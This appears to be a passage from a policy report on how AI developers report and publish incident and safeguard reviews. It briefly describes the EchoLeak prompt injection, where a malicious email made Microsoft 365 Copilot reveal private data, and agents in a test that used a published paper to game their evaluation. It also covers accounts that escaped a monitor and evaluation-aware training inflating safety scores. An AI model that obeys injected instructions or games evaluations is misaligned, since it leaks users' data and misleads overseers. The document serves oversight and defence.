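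Under the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the code commit to giving authorities the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root causes. Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what evidence to use. The same information would be valuable after a near miss, but the draft's commitment applies to serious incidents.

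None of these definitions would generally require a company to report that a safeguard had worked or to explain why it worked. The voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 come closer, because they define a control incident by whether an agent crossed its limits rather than by whether harm occurred.

Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. Sidhu and colleagues note that this could overwhelm both companies and authorities, especially if someone has to read each report. Regulators could instead require the total number of times each safeguard was challenged and failed, with full reports only for the closest calls. Engineers would also need a confidential way to report near misses, as pilots have, because a company's totals can omit anything its staff are afraid to mention.

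### Deciding what to publish

A published review lets outsiders check a developer's conclusions. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript only in September, when it withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed. If it had released the transcript in July, with the original claim, readers could have found the contrary evidence themselves.

Other developers also need enough detail to work out which remedy would help them. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal private data. The public notices described what had happened but not why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken commands hidden in the email for its user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. A developer with a similar product would want to know which, because the first problem requires a better way of separating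 trusted from untrusted text, while the second requires a change in how the model responds.

The same details can help an attacker. In the sales-report case, three accounts need no code, and publishing that before fixing them would invite attacks. The company could publish after the fix and leave out the account names and the monitor's exact threshold. Readers could still learn that automated accounts often escape login checks, which is the finding most likely to apply elsewhere.

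AI agents may read the review too. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used the published paper about their test to work out answers, and mistakenly concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts. Published reviews can also end up in later models' training data, and training on documents about evaluations can by itself make models score as safer. A developer can reasonably publish what it learned from a test, but publishing the test itself will make later results harder to trust. The developer should keep its set-aside events private and let an outside reviewer inspect them.

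A developer may also publish its successes mainly as advertising. Suppose it reviews 40 blocked actions and concludes that the safeguard was sound in 30 and lucky in 10. If it publishes only 12 of the 30, every published case is accurate, but readers will see a safeguard that was sound in 12 of 12 cases instead of 30 of 40. The simplest protection is a public list of every review the developer opens, with a one-line result for each, even when the details must stay private. Anthropic says it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. These criteria will be most useful if the company sets them before it knows a review's result and includes reviews that find a success was luck.
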